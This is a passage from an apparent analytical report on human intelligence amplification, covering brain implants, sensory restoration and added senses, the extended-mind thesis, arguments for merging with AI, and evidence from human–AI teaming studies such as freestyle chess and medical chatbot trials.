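Deadwyler and colleagues partially tested this in rats. Trained "donor" rats did the lever task at the same time as "recipients" that knew the basic rule but had never had to remember a lever for more than a few seconds. When a donor's hippocampus produced a strong memory pattern, the researchers sent it to the matching electrodes in the recipient's brain, then made the recipient wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Recipients did better with the donated patterns than on similar trials without them.

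So some patterns carry over between brains, at least in rats. But the memory was a choice between two levers, which is a single bit of information, and both rats were pressing the lever on the same side at about the same time. The donated pattern may have needed only to strengthen a memory the recipient was already forming. Roeder and colleagues had to derive separate patterns for each patient, even for categories as broad as "animal", and those patterns were not very specific. Bostrom's objection therefore still applies to complex ideas.

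Skills would be harder to copy than facts. Jiang uses the example of a pianist, whose brain activity fits the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and her habits of correcting mistakes. Someone with different hands would need a different pattern of activity. Stimulation might speed up practice, but it could not install the skill directly.

### Joining brains to brains

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives another reason to be skeptical of connecting brains to computers, which is that programmers do not know how to write software whose output would be useful to a thinking brain. Neurons, however, organize themselves when connected to other neurons, so one proposal is to put electrodes in several areas of the same brain and link them with wires or optical fibers. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of the human brain by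 volume but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant areas is important for intelligence. Artificial links could be faster and thinner than the natural ones.

Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably take over a million. Both the million and the theory behind it are guesses, but a million is small compared with the roughly 200 million natural fibers that connect the two halves of the brain. It would add only half of one percent. Getting from 10,000 to a million requires between six and seven doublings, which would take about 13 years if the number of connections doubled every two years, or about 46 if it doubled every seven.

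Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. If each one killed ten, a million electrodes would destroy 10 million neurons, less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 16 billion in the cortex. But the losses would be concentrated in the areas that the project was trying to improve, and each electrode could also damage blood vessels and passing fibers. Thinner or softer electrodes would have to solve this problem before the number of electrodes could grow very far.

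A link between two people's brains might need only thousands of connections, which makes it the easiest version to try. It would be faster than speech and might convey half-formed impressions that they could not put into words. But two connected people are not the same as one person with two brains, and it is uncertain whether they would solve problems that they could not solve by talking. Another idea is to connect a person to brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which could in principle supply any number of extra neurons, but nobody knows how to grow tissue that would be useful for thinking. Surgeons might also transplant more than 100 million new neurons directly into the brain, although this would not help much if communication between distant parts of the brain limits thought.

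Adults could use any of these methods that worked. But each new generation of hardware would need surgery, healing and time for the brain to learn to use it, and these fixed delays would rule out runaway enhancement.

### Where the companies stand

Neuralink, the best-known implant company, announced on November 25, 2026, that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Its device is still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far, and that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, may be eligible for the trial. Neuralink did not say how many participants it wants or how long the trial will last. Bradford Smith, an earlier participant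 with ALS, can type and communicate using only his brain signals.

All of that concerns control of a device. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Musk's larger aim, which is for people and machines to become one. Nothing Neuralink's patients have done so far tests whether an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent.

Chinese programs have also concentrated on control. In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that a man who had lost all four limbs was playing chess and racing games through an implant. The same year, Chinese ministries published a plan to build an internationally competitive BCI industry by 2030.

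Two American companies hope to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it would try to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound. Subsense is working on charged nanoparticles that a person would inhale through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The company wants to start with medical uses and eventually sell to consumers. Kurzweil, a well-known advocate of the singularity who became an adviser to Subsense in September, says the ultimate goal is to merge the smartphone with the brain. The cap that Subsense displayed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

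## Enhanced and added senses

Perceptual enhancement aims to bring more information into the brain, unlike the implants that let paralyzed people control a cursor. New observations have often led to new ideas, so people who perceived more of the world might understand things that nobody understands now.

There are four kinds of change, and they reach the brain by different paths.

| Kind of change | Example | How the signal reaches the brain |
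|---|---|---|
| Restoring a lost sense | An implant under a damaged retina | Through surviving cells in the eye, or through electrodes in the brain's visual area |
| Substituting one sense for another | A cane that turns distance into sound for a blind user | Through a healthy sense, here hearing |
| Extending the range of a sense | Contact lenses that turn infrared light into visible light | Through the usual cells of that sense |
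| Adding a new sense | A belt that vibrates on the side facing north | Through a borrowed sense, here touch |

Only the first two are clearly therapy, and the same equipment can serve more than one purpose. For example, an implant that shows a blind person the picture from an ordinary camera restores sight, but with an infrared camera it would let them detect light that people normally can't see.

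### Restoring sight

The implant with the best results so far is PRIMA, which treats a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. In this disease the light-sensitive cells at the center of the retina die, but many of the nerve cells that received their signals survive. A surgeon places a chip 2 millimeters wide under the damaged area. The patient wears glasses with a camera, a pocket computer processes the picture, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into electric pulses that stimulate the surviving cells, and the optic nerve carries the signal to the brain as usual.

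*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 patients with an average age of 79. A year after surgery, 26 of the 32 patients tested could read at least two more lines of an eye chart than before, and the average gain was about five lines. Counting the six untested patients as failures lowers the success rate from 81 to 68 percent. The trial had no comparison group. Half of the patients had at least one serious complication. Most of these complications were mild or moderate in severity, and nearly all that arose in the first two months cleared up.

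The restored vision is crude. Without magnification, its sharpness averaged 20/417, so letters had to be about 21 times as large as a person with normal sight needs. The American threshold for legal blindness is 20/200. The chip alone gave patients roughly the sharpness they already had at the edges of their sight, so much of the gain on the eye chart came from software that let them magnify the picture up to 12 times and raise its contrast. PRIMA still did better than optical magnifiers, which typically help patients read two or three more lines on the chart. Most patients used it to read letters, numbers or words at home, but a questionnaire about daily life showed no change. Holz and colleagues think the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little.

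Science Corp., the American company that makes PRIMA, announced on July 22, 2026, that it had clearance to sell the device in 30 European countries. Its chief executive, Max Hodak, compared the vision it provides to looking through a straw (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). Each device will probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An earlier retinal implant, Argus II, gave even coarser vision, and its maker later stopped supporting it.

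PRIMA cannot help someone whose retina or optic nerve no longer works at all. For these people, researchers put electrodes into the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes sight. Each pulse of current makes the person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, and a computer tries to build a picture out of many such spots. On October 29, 2026, Rush University Medical Center announced that surgeons had implanted one such device, the intracortical visual prosthesis, in a third patient, after earlier operations in 2022 and 2024. It has 34 wireless stimulators with 544 electrodes in total.

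Even if every electrode produced a separate spot, the picture would have only 544 dots. In *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, Laws (2026) reports that the team compares it to looking through the holes of a colander. Users cannot recognize faces or read, and they still need a cane. The researchers want to test whether the device can help with simpler visual tasks, first in the laboratory and then at home.

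Neuralink's Blindsight would also stimulate the visual cortex, using pictures from a camera. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Musk described the first human implant as imminent, so nobody appears to have one yet. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the device "breakthrough" status in 2024, which speeds up its review but does not mean the agency has found it safe or effective.

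Musk has also promised more than restoring lost sight, claiming that Blindsight will work even for people who "have never seen" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*). That is much harder than helping someone who went blind as an adult. In people blind from birth, brain areas that normally handle vision can take on other tasks, such as locating objects by sound. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2024) notes that the brain reorganizes itself this way readily in infancy, with much less evidence of it at later ages. An adult who has never seen might perceive flashes from the implant but be unable to make them into a scene.

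### Extending the range of sight

People cannot see infrared light because its photons carry too little energy to trigger the pigments in the retina. *Near infrared spatiotemporal color vision in humans* (Ma, Chen et al., 2025) describes contact lenses that overcome this limit with nanoparticles that absorb infrared light and give off visible light. The eye responds to this light as it does to any other visible light, so the brain has little to learn.

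According to Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light*, wearers could pick up Morse code from a flickering infrared LED and tell which direction the light came from. They did better with their eyes closed, because near-infrared light passes through the eyelids more easily than the visible light that interferes with it. Another version of the lenses turned different infrared wavelengths into different visible colors.

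The lenses are still far from providing night vision. DW reports that the particles scatter light and blur the image. mivision's *Infrared Contact Lenses Give Super Vision* notes that the particles respond only to infrared light from an LED. A particle must absorb at least two infrared photons to produce one visible photon, which rarely happens in dim light. The lenses would not reveal body heat in any case, because warm bodies emit most of their infrared at wavelengths near 10 micrometers and the lenses stop working at 1.6 micrometers.

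*Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (Fu, Zou et al., 2026) describes 23-gram glasses that do not need such intense light. One layer detects infrared and produces a current, which makes another layer glow. A weak current produces red light, and a stronger one adds blue-green. The strength of the current depends on both the wavelength and the brightness of the infrared, so a bright source at a long wavelength could produce the same color as a dimmer source at a shorter one.

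The color "olo" is a stranger kind of extension. The retina has three types of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their ranges overlap, so any natural light that stimulates the medium cones also stimulates at least one other type. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each volunteer's eye. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements and delivered about 100,000 laser pulses a second, aiming to stimulate only the medium cones.

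The five volunteers, three of whom were coauthors of the paper, saw olo, an extremely saturated blue-green. They had to dilute it with white to match it to the purest natural light of a similar hue, so it lay outside the normal range of human color. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses at the wrong cones, the volunteers saw the laser's ordinary color. The researchers estimated that even with their best aim, two-thirds of the light that the cones captured went to neighbors of the intended cell. The patch of color was less than one degree across, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Discover Magazine's *Laser tech may have discovered a new color* reports that outside researchers dispute whether olo is a new color.

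Olo is a new experience, but it gives the viewer no new information about the world, because a computer decides where it appears. A fourth type of cone would provide new information, because someone who had one could distinguish lights that look identical to everyone else. Fong and colleagues hope to imitate such a cone by stimulating some of a person's cones as if they contained a different pigment. They cite an experiment in which gene therapy gave adult squirrel monkeys a third type of cone, and the monkeys then behaved as if they had three-color vision. This suggests that an adult brain can use an additional dimension of color.

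### Adding a sense of direction

Many animals sense the earth's magnetic field, but researchers have not reliably found this ability in people. The feelSpace belt indicates north through touch. It contains an electronic compass and a ring of small vibrating elements, and the element nearest north vibrates continuously. As the wearer turns, the vibration moves around the waist.

In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks, while five others did the same amount of outdoor navigation without it. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space. Places and objects seemed to them to have a direction, and many felt that their mental map had grown, but they did not feel a magnetic field. In tests, the belt made no significant difference to how well the wearers could find their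 way back to a starting point.

The second experiment was larger and found measurable benefits. Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks, then let them explore a virtual town for two and a half hours. A control group of 26 explored the town without a belt or any training. Comparing the medians of the two groups, the belt wearers:

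- pointed toward unseen buildings with an error about 10 degrees smaller,
- placed buildings about 22 meters closer to the correct distance,
- found their way to a destination about 44 seconds faster.

All of these effects were small by the usual statistical standard. The largest difference, about 80 degrees, came when people pointed north with the belt switched off, but nobody had told the control group which way north was. The belt wearers had also actively practiced with their new sense for more than two hours a day, while the control group had done nothing comparable. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from six weeks of paying attention to directions.

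The control groups in both experiments had no compass of any kind, so nobody knows whether feeling north on the skin works better than seeing it on a screen. That comparison matters more for the singularity, because it would show whether an added sense gives people something that an instrument cannot. If it doesn't, the belt is a hands-free compass, which could still be valuable, especially to someone who cannot see a screen. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* mentions two blind people who got about more easily with the belt and felt safer crossing open spaces.

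Animals can receive a new sense more directly. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, describes rats whose infrared detectors stimulated the brain area that handles touch. The rats learned to use the signal and kept their sense of touch. Detecting a light source is a simple task, though, so the experiment does not show that a brain can learn to use a more complex new sense.

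### How the brain learns a new signal

A new signal starts as a code that the user has to work out. In the best-known early demonstration, in 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues showed that blind people could learn to recognize and locate objects from patterns that a camera system produced on their skin. Active use is important because people who move the camera and feel the pattern shift learn which changes come from their own movements and which come from the world. König and colleagues mention the objection that the result is more like reading than seeing. A reader gets words from marks on a page but does not hear the marks as sounds.

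One way to tell a code from a sense is to check whether the brain blends the new signal with the old ones. When two independent cues give information about the same thing, the best possible combination has a smaller error than either:

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1/a² + 1/b²)

Here a and b are the typical errors of the two cues. Suppose a person can judge a distance by eye to within 10 centimeters. A new sense that is equally accurate would reduce the error to about 7 centimeters. One with an error of 20 centimeters would reduce it to only about 9. A poor new sense therefore adds little to a good existing one, even if the brain uses it perfectly.

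Adults seem to vary in how well they combine a new sensory cue with a familiar one. In *Learning new perceptual skills* (Scheller, Aston and colleagues, 2026), 78 people spent about an hour learning to judge depth from the pitch of a tone. With two familiar visual cues, 52 of 70 people were more precise than with the better cue alone. With one visual cue and the tone, only 31 of 63 people were more precise than with the better cue alone, and the group as a whole showed no gain. Half would seem to improve by chance even if the tone were useless, but repeated tests suggested that the differences between people were real. Some people may therefore be able to combine a new cue with a familiar one quickly, while others cannot.

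People can also use a signal well before it becomes automatic. In *A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue*, volunteers learned to adjust their lifting force to a tone that indicated an object's weight. A familiar cue such as size also creates an illusion, in which the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter because people expect it to weigh more. The tone did not create this illusion, and volunteers reported weights that agreed with it.

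An hour of training is very short compared with the years a child takes to learn to see. In interviews by Nardini and colleagues, people said they noticed the familiar and new signals separately at first, but sometimes experienced them together after training. Longer training might strengthen this effect, but the strongest results would probably come from starting in infancy.

### Could wider perception bring about a singularity?

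Vinge thought that his proposed experiments on embryos might eventually produce animals with extra sense paths and interesting intellectual abilities. The idea is that a growing brain would organize itself around the new input, as it does around sight and hearing, and might develop ways of thinking that suit it. If people grew up with extra senses, their ideas might be as hard for others to follow as color is for someone blind from birth. If so, others could no longer predict their actions.

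But being hard to predict is not enough for a singularity, because a person can experience the world in an alien way without solving problems any better. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* describes infrared detection in pit vipers, boas and pythons. This sense helps them find prey, but it has not made them intellectually superior to other animals.

The telescope is the best historical case for the argument, because the data it provided quickly allowed a new understanding. In 1610 Galileo announced that he had seen moons circling Jupiter, which meant that not everything in the heavens went around the earth. People could not have discovered those moons just by thinking about what they saw with the naked eye.

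The same history also shows how much depends on interpretation. Copernicus published his sun-centered system in 1543, decades before anyone pointed a telescope at the sky. Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements. Others could have used the same measurements, but finding the ellipse took Kepler years of calculation. The telescope also did not alter Galileo's brain. Anyone who looked through one could see the moons, and an astronomer could publish drawings for people who had no telescope.

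Instruments have since gone far beyond anything a new sense organ is likely to provide. Astronomers work with radio waves and X-rays, and a cheap thermal camera shows body heat that the infrared lenses would miss. A computer turns the data into pictures or numbers that ordinary eyes can see. A scientist who could sense X-rays directly would have the same data in another form, and would still face the same limit of about 10 bits per second as everyone else. Nardini and colleagues likewise see a crucial bottleneck in how the brain processes signals, more than in the devices.

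This objection only partly applies to someone born with an extra sense. She would not have to decode the signal, and might notice patterns at a glance that others would find only by searching through data. A child who grew up sensing the chemistry of the air, for example, might become a remarkable chemist. Graphs already give people some of this ability by turning numbers into shapes, which the brain is very good at recognizing.

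Most people have one more dimension of color vision than people with the severe form of red-green color blindness, so by that standard they were born with an extended sense. It helps them pick ripe fruit and read colored maps but doesn't give them a decisive advantage in science. John Dalton, who helped found modern atomic theory, was color-blind and wrote one of the first scientific accounts of the condition. A new sense might matter more than an additional dimension of an old one, but this comparison gives no reason to expect an enormous effect.

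A new sense also does not supply the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs. Seeing more can help people build better instruments for seeing, as when chipmakers inspect their products with electron microscopes whose computers depend on chips. But this loop depends on instruments, and connecting them to people's nerves would add no obvious benefit. If people had to acquire the sense early in life, each round of improvement would also take a generation. Wider perception could speed up particular sciences, but it seems unlikely to start a singularity unless it also makes people better at interpreting what they perceive.

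### Who decides what the user sees

A device that adds to what people perceive can also distort it. The clearest example is augmented reality, in which glasses or lenses add computer graphics to the wearer's view. Software recognizes what is in front of the camera, determines what to change and draws the result. It can label a building or highlight a hazard. If the display covers the whole view, the software can also hide an object by drawing over it.

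Whoever controls the software therefore has power over what its users believe is in front of them. A company could make a sponsor's shop stand out and dim its competitor's. A government could require the glasses to hide a protest banner, and a single update would hide it from every user. A floating label is fairly easy to notice because it does not look like part of the street, but a missing banner is much harder to notice because the gap looks like an ordinary wall. People normally settle disagreements about what is there by looking again, which will not help if they use the same device.

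Visual implants have to filter what their users see. A camera image may contain a million pixels and PRIMA's chip has 378, so the software has to discard nearly all of the image. Someone has to decide whether the outline of a door matters more than the expression on a face. These choices can be benign. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* describes work on enhancing faces, for example, and a patient who wants to recognize her family would probably welcome the change. But the same processing step could serve someone else's purposes, and she would have no easy way to tell.

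The danger depends on what the user can compare the picture with. Someone who suspects augmented-reality glasses can take them off. PRIMA's users keep their natural side vision and can see through the glasses, and in the trial they set the zoom and brightness themselves. A totally blind person with an implant in the visual cortex would have no other vision to check the picture against. Someone with an added sense would be in a similar position, because few other people could confirm its signals. If the belt's maker shifted its signal for north by 20 degrees, a wearer who had come to feel direction as part of the landscape might trust the belt over a map.

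Designers could reduce the risk by giving every device a mode that shows the camera's picture with minimal processing, and by letting users choose the filters and see when they change. These measures would let outsiders test what the software leaves out, although the software would still influence a 378-pixel image. The device would also hold a record of what its user had looked at, which is partly a matter of rights over mental data. A company could still decide what the user saw next even if it never looked at that record.

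## People and AI systems working as one

Unlike new senses and implants, networks and intimate interfaces, the second and third of Vinge's routes, mostly leave a person's body unchanged. They change what counts as the thinker. A biologist who works all day with an AI model can solve problems she could not solve alone. If she and the model count as one thinker, she could become part of a superintelligence just because the model improved, without any change to her brain, but whether she still decided anything would be a separate question.

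### When a tool becomes part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the best-known argument that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000, so players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if using the implant is thinking, so is using the button. Objecting that the button is outside the head assumes that the mind ends at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

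Their second example is about beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she remembered it. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about beliefs from the claim about processing, and considers the claim about beliefs more contentious.

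One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory can also fail, for example when she is drunk. Another objection is that reading a notebook is slow, but someone with an unusually slow memory still has beliefs. Vinge suggested that a future ethics might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. By that standard, the notebook would probably be outside Otto's mind.

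Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies these features to three aids.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Chatbot | Implanted AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | For heavy users | Probably |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Usually | Yes, while the device works |
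| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Only if uncritical | Likely, if answers feel like memories |
| The person consciously accepted the information earlier | Yes | Not for new answers | Not for new answers |

A chatbot that retrieves notes its user wrote is much like Otto's notebook. One that composes a new answer isn't retrieving something the user already believed, but it may still be part of how the user thinks, as the Tetris button is. Because generative AI also contributes content of its own, *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places it between creation that a person steers from within and ordinary extended thought. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) argues that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature.

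Moving the same AI model into the skull would not change this conclusion much, since by Clark and Chalmers' own argument location does not matter. It could make the user less critical, though, because an answer that arrived like a memory might be harder to recognize as the machine's than one on a screen.

The third feature is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI by making it part of their own mind. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) imagine a man called Theodore who always accepts his AI adviser's moral advice without hesitation. On the extended mind thesis, one could say that Theodore is reasoning about ethics whenever the adviser does. But he never checks the advice, and if he began to, the adviser would count less clearly as part of his mind. It is hard for a person to trust an AI system as she trusts her own memory while also examining its work as an outsider would.

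Being part of one system also does not determine who controls it. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him. Even if her memory was part of his mind, she was still a separate person with her own plans. An AI system could similarly be part of someone's mind and have its own goals.

### Networks of people and machines

Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence excluded companies and scientific communities because they are not single intellects. His later book allowed for such groups. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition of a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. A network could therefore qualify without becoming a single mind, but it would have to far outdo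 existing organizations, including the scientific community, which is a demanding standard.

Better communication might help groups work together. Vinge proposed software that would keep a group focused and separate its members' expertise from their egos. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the help that administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early discussion network.

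If AI joins such a network, it may come to supply most of the intelligence. A commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit and could keep AI under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, similarly argued that the human side of a network stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. Suppose AI does 1 percent as much useful thinking as the people in a network, and that this amount doubles every year while theirs stays the same. The AI would overtake them in the seventh year, and after fourteen years it would do about 160 times as much.

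A shared AI model can also make a network worse at catching mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy a model that is right 90 percent of the time, each person will be right more often, but the majority's accuracy will fall to 90 percent because everyone makes the same mistakes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) cites an experiment that found a milder version of this effect: stories written with AI help were more similar to each other than stories written without it.

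*GPT is all you need* proposes "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence distributed over people and AI agents, with human minds as irreplaceable components. Engineers can design a system that requires a human contribution, but the case for merging with AI depends on whether the system would perform worse without that contribution.

### The argument for merging

Kurzweil, Musk and Altman all argue that people should join with AI instead of competing with it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expects tiny devices in the brain to add nonbiological thinking to biological thinking. He thinks humanity will continue this way and so has no rival to fear. According to Erler and Müller, Musk argues that progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that it is much less clear how this would work.

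Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, also titled *The Merge*, that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He wrote that it could involve electrodes, or that people could just become very close friends with a chatbot. OpenAI has since invested in Merge Labs, the brain–computer interface company he co-founded. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI's hope that such interfaces will give people "a more direct way to express intent".

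In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for such interfaces, Pugnet (2026) argues that AI is improving faster than people's ability to direct it through keyboards and screens, which he calls the bandwidth problem. He thinks constraining AI from outside may work for a few years, but that only "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions directly to the machine, will last.

The argument for merging with AI is that AI will far exceed unaided people, that people who fall far behind will lose influence, and that joining with AI will give people its abilities while leaving them in charge. The third claim is the weakest. Altman's own evidence that the merge had begun was that "our phones control us" and that social media feeds determine how people feel. In both examples, people are closely coupled to technology but have lost control. A faster connection would not obviously help, because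 a user whose implant carried commands at the speed of speech would still have to work out which commands to give.

Pugnet's partial answer is that brain signals could also train AI to learn what people value. That might work, but the benefit would come from the AI having good values. Once it had learned them, people would be just as safe without it being connected to anyone's brain.

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) asks who would own the computers that ran merged minds and who would get to join, and expects nearly everyone to be excluded. Torres is mainly attacking the extreme version of merging, in which people upload their minds. Ownership matters in the milder versions too, since someone who thinks with a rented model depends on the company that rents it out.

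### How a useful partner becomes a brake

Critics of merging predict that as the machine part improves, the human part will add less and eventually slow the combined system down. Kurzweil accepts much of this. He treats biological intelligence as essentially fixed and expects the nonbiological part to grow until it predominates. He doesn't see this as a loss, because he counts the result as human.

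The same person can go from helping an AI system to hindering it. Suppose she reviews the system's answers to yes-or-no questions. She corrects 80 percent of its errors but also wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers.

| AI accuracy alone | Errors she fixes per 100 answers | Correct answers she spoils | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 16 | 4 | 92 percent |
| 95 percent | 4 | 4.75 | 94.25 percent |
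| 99 percent | 0.8 | 4.95 | 94.85 percent |

As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake, even though her own skill has not changed. Once the AI is right more than about 94 percent of the time, the pair does worse than the AI alone. To stay useful, she must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

Speed creates the same pressure. A project might take nine hours of work from the AI and one hour from her. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the project takes about 65 minutes, and her work takes up 60 of them. A competitor who also gives the human's part to the AI finishes in six minutes.

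### Human–computer chess

People have tested this prediction in chess for longer than in any other activity. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting human–computer teams into tournaments to see whether they could outplay either partner alone. Garry Kasparov organized the first such event in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format, he and Veselin Topalov used the same software and drew 3–3 before Kasparov won the tiebreak. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. He concluded that the computers had canceled his advantage in calculating tactics. Viswanathan Anand won the next three events, then lost the last one to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

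In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines. Kasparov credited their skill at choosing which positions to examine and comparing the programs' advice, which had become more important than skill at chess itself.

That advantage did not last either. For perhaps fifteen years after a machine first beat the world champion, a skilled partner could still improve a machine's play. But programs kept improving until a human partner could rarely find a better move, and overruling the machine was usually a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw, partly because perfect play probably leads to a draw, so there may be little left for anyone to add.

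Chess is an unusually favorable case for the machine because the rules fix the goal. A hospital or a government has to decide what it is trying to achieve before it can ask an AI system for the best way to do it. Chess results are therefore good evidence about who finds the best moves, but they don't help much in deciding who should choose the goals.

### Experiments on human–AI teams

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by about 0.23. They outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The reviewer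 example fits this pattern, but the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and used AI far weaker than today's.

Studies published in 2025 tested newer models, which later ones have also surpassed. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. That is a real gain for the people involved, but the study had no AI-only group, so its results can't show how much they added to what the model would have produced alone.

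*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, by Bean and colleagues, compares language models working alone with people using them. The study's 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked.

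The participants had the facts in writing and could have typed them all in, yet many left out important details or did not follow a correct suggestion. Supporters of brain–computer interfaces might still see this as a bandwidth problem, but a faster link would help only if it also identified the relevant facts, and then the AI would be doing even more of the thinking.

### Losing skills and feeling augmented

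Using a tool to reduce mental work is called cognitive offloading. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that people worried about its effects long before chatbots. *Mindware*, an article on critical thinking, cites earlier studies on how search engines affect memory and how habitual use of satellite navigation harms people's ability to find their way without it. The concern matters more for a person merged with an AI system than for a driver, because the merged person would need her own judgment to supervise the AI.

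In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics, then an exam without AI. Students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on the exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores. The harm therefore depended on how students used the AI, and a designer could avoid most of it.

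The other study, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at doctors who already had the skill. It examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers adopted it and 22.4 percent afterward. This was not a randomized trial, and other things may have changed over the same months, but a drop of about a fifth is large enough to take seriously.

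People can also adopt an AI system's mistakes. Gesnot describes a 2023 experiment in which people who followed a biased system's recommendations began to make the same errors, even when they knew that its advice could be wrong. Warning people about such errors would therefore not be enough to keep their judgment independent.

Not every lost skill matters. Erler and Müller point out that someone who delegates his retirement investments may reasonably prefer to spend his time on something else. They worry more about moral judgment, because a person who can only repeat an adviser's reasons has failed to develop an important part of himself.

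People who believe a technology is enhancing them can behave differently even when it does nothing. *Digital Human-Centered Augmentation Technologies* (Villa Salazar, 2025) includes an experiment in which volunteers played a card game that rewarded them for turning over more cards but penalized them for hitting a bad one. Researchers told them that a device was improving their thinking with sounds too high or low to hear, but it played no sounds. The more improvement people expected, the more risks they took, and they still believed the device had helped after using it. The experiment was small and the stakes were low, but someone connected to a powerful AI system would have much better grounds for confidence, and might extend it to decisions where the system was no help.

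### What real authority would require

Vinge paraphrases the writer David Brin's hope that computers could supply the processing power while the human part supplied what people have always been good at, "desire, setting goals and aims". This division of labor is sensible because it does not require people to keep up with the machine. Heads of government routinely direct experts who know far more than they do. This works because they can dismiss an adviser, get a second opinion, and refuse to act.

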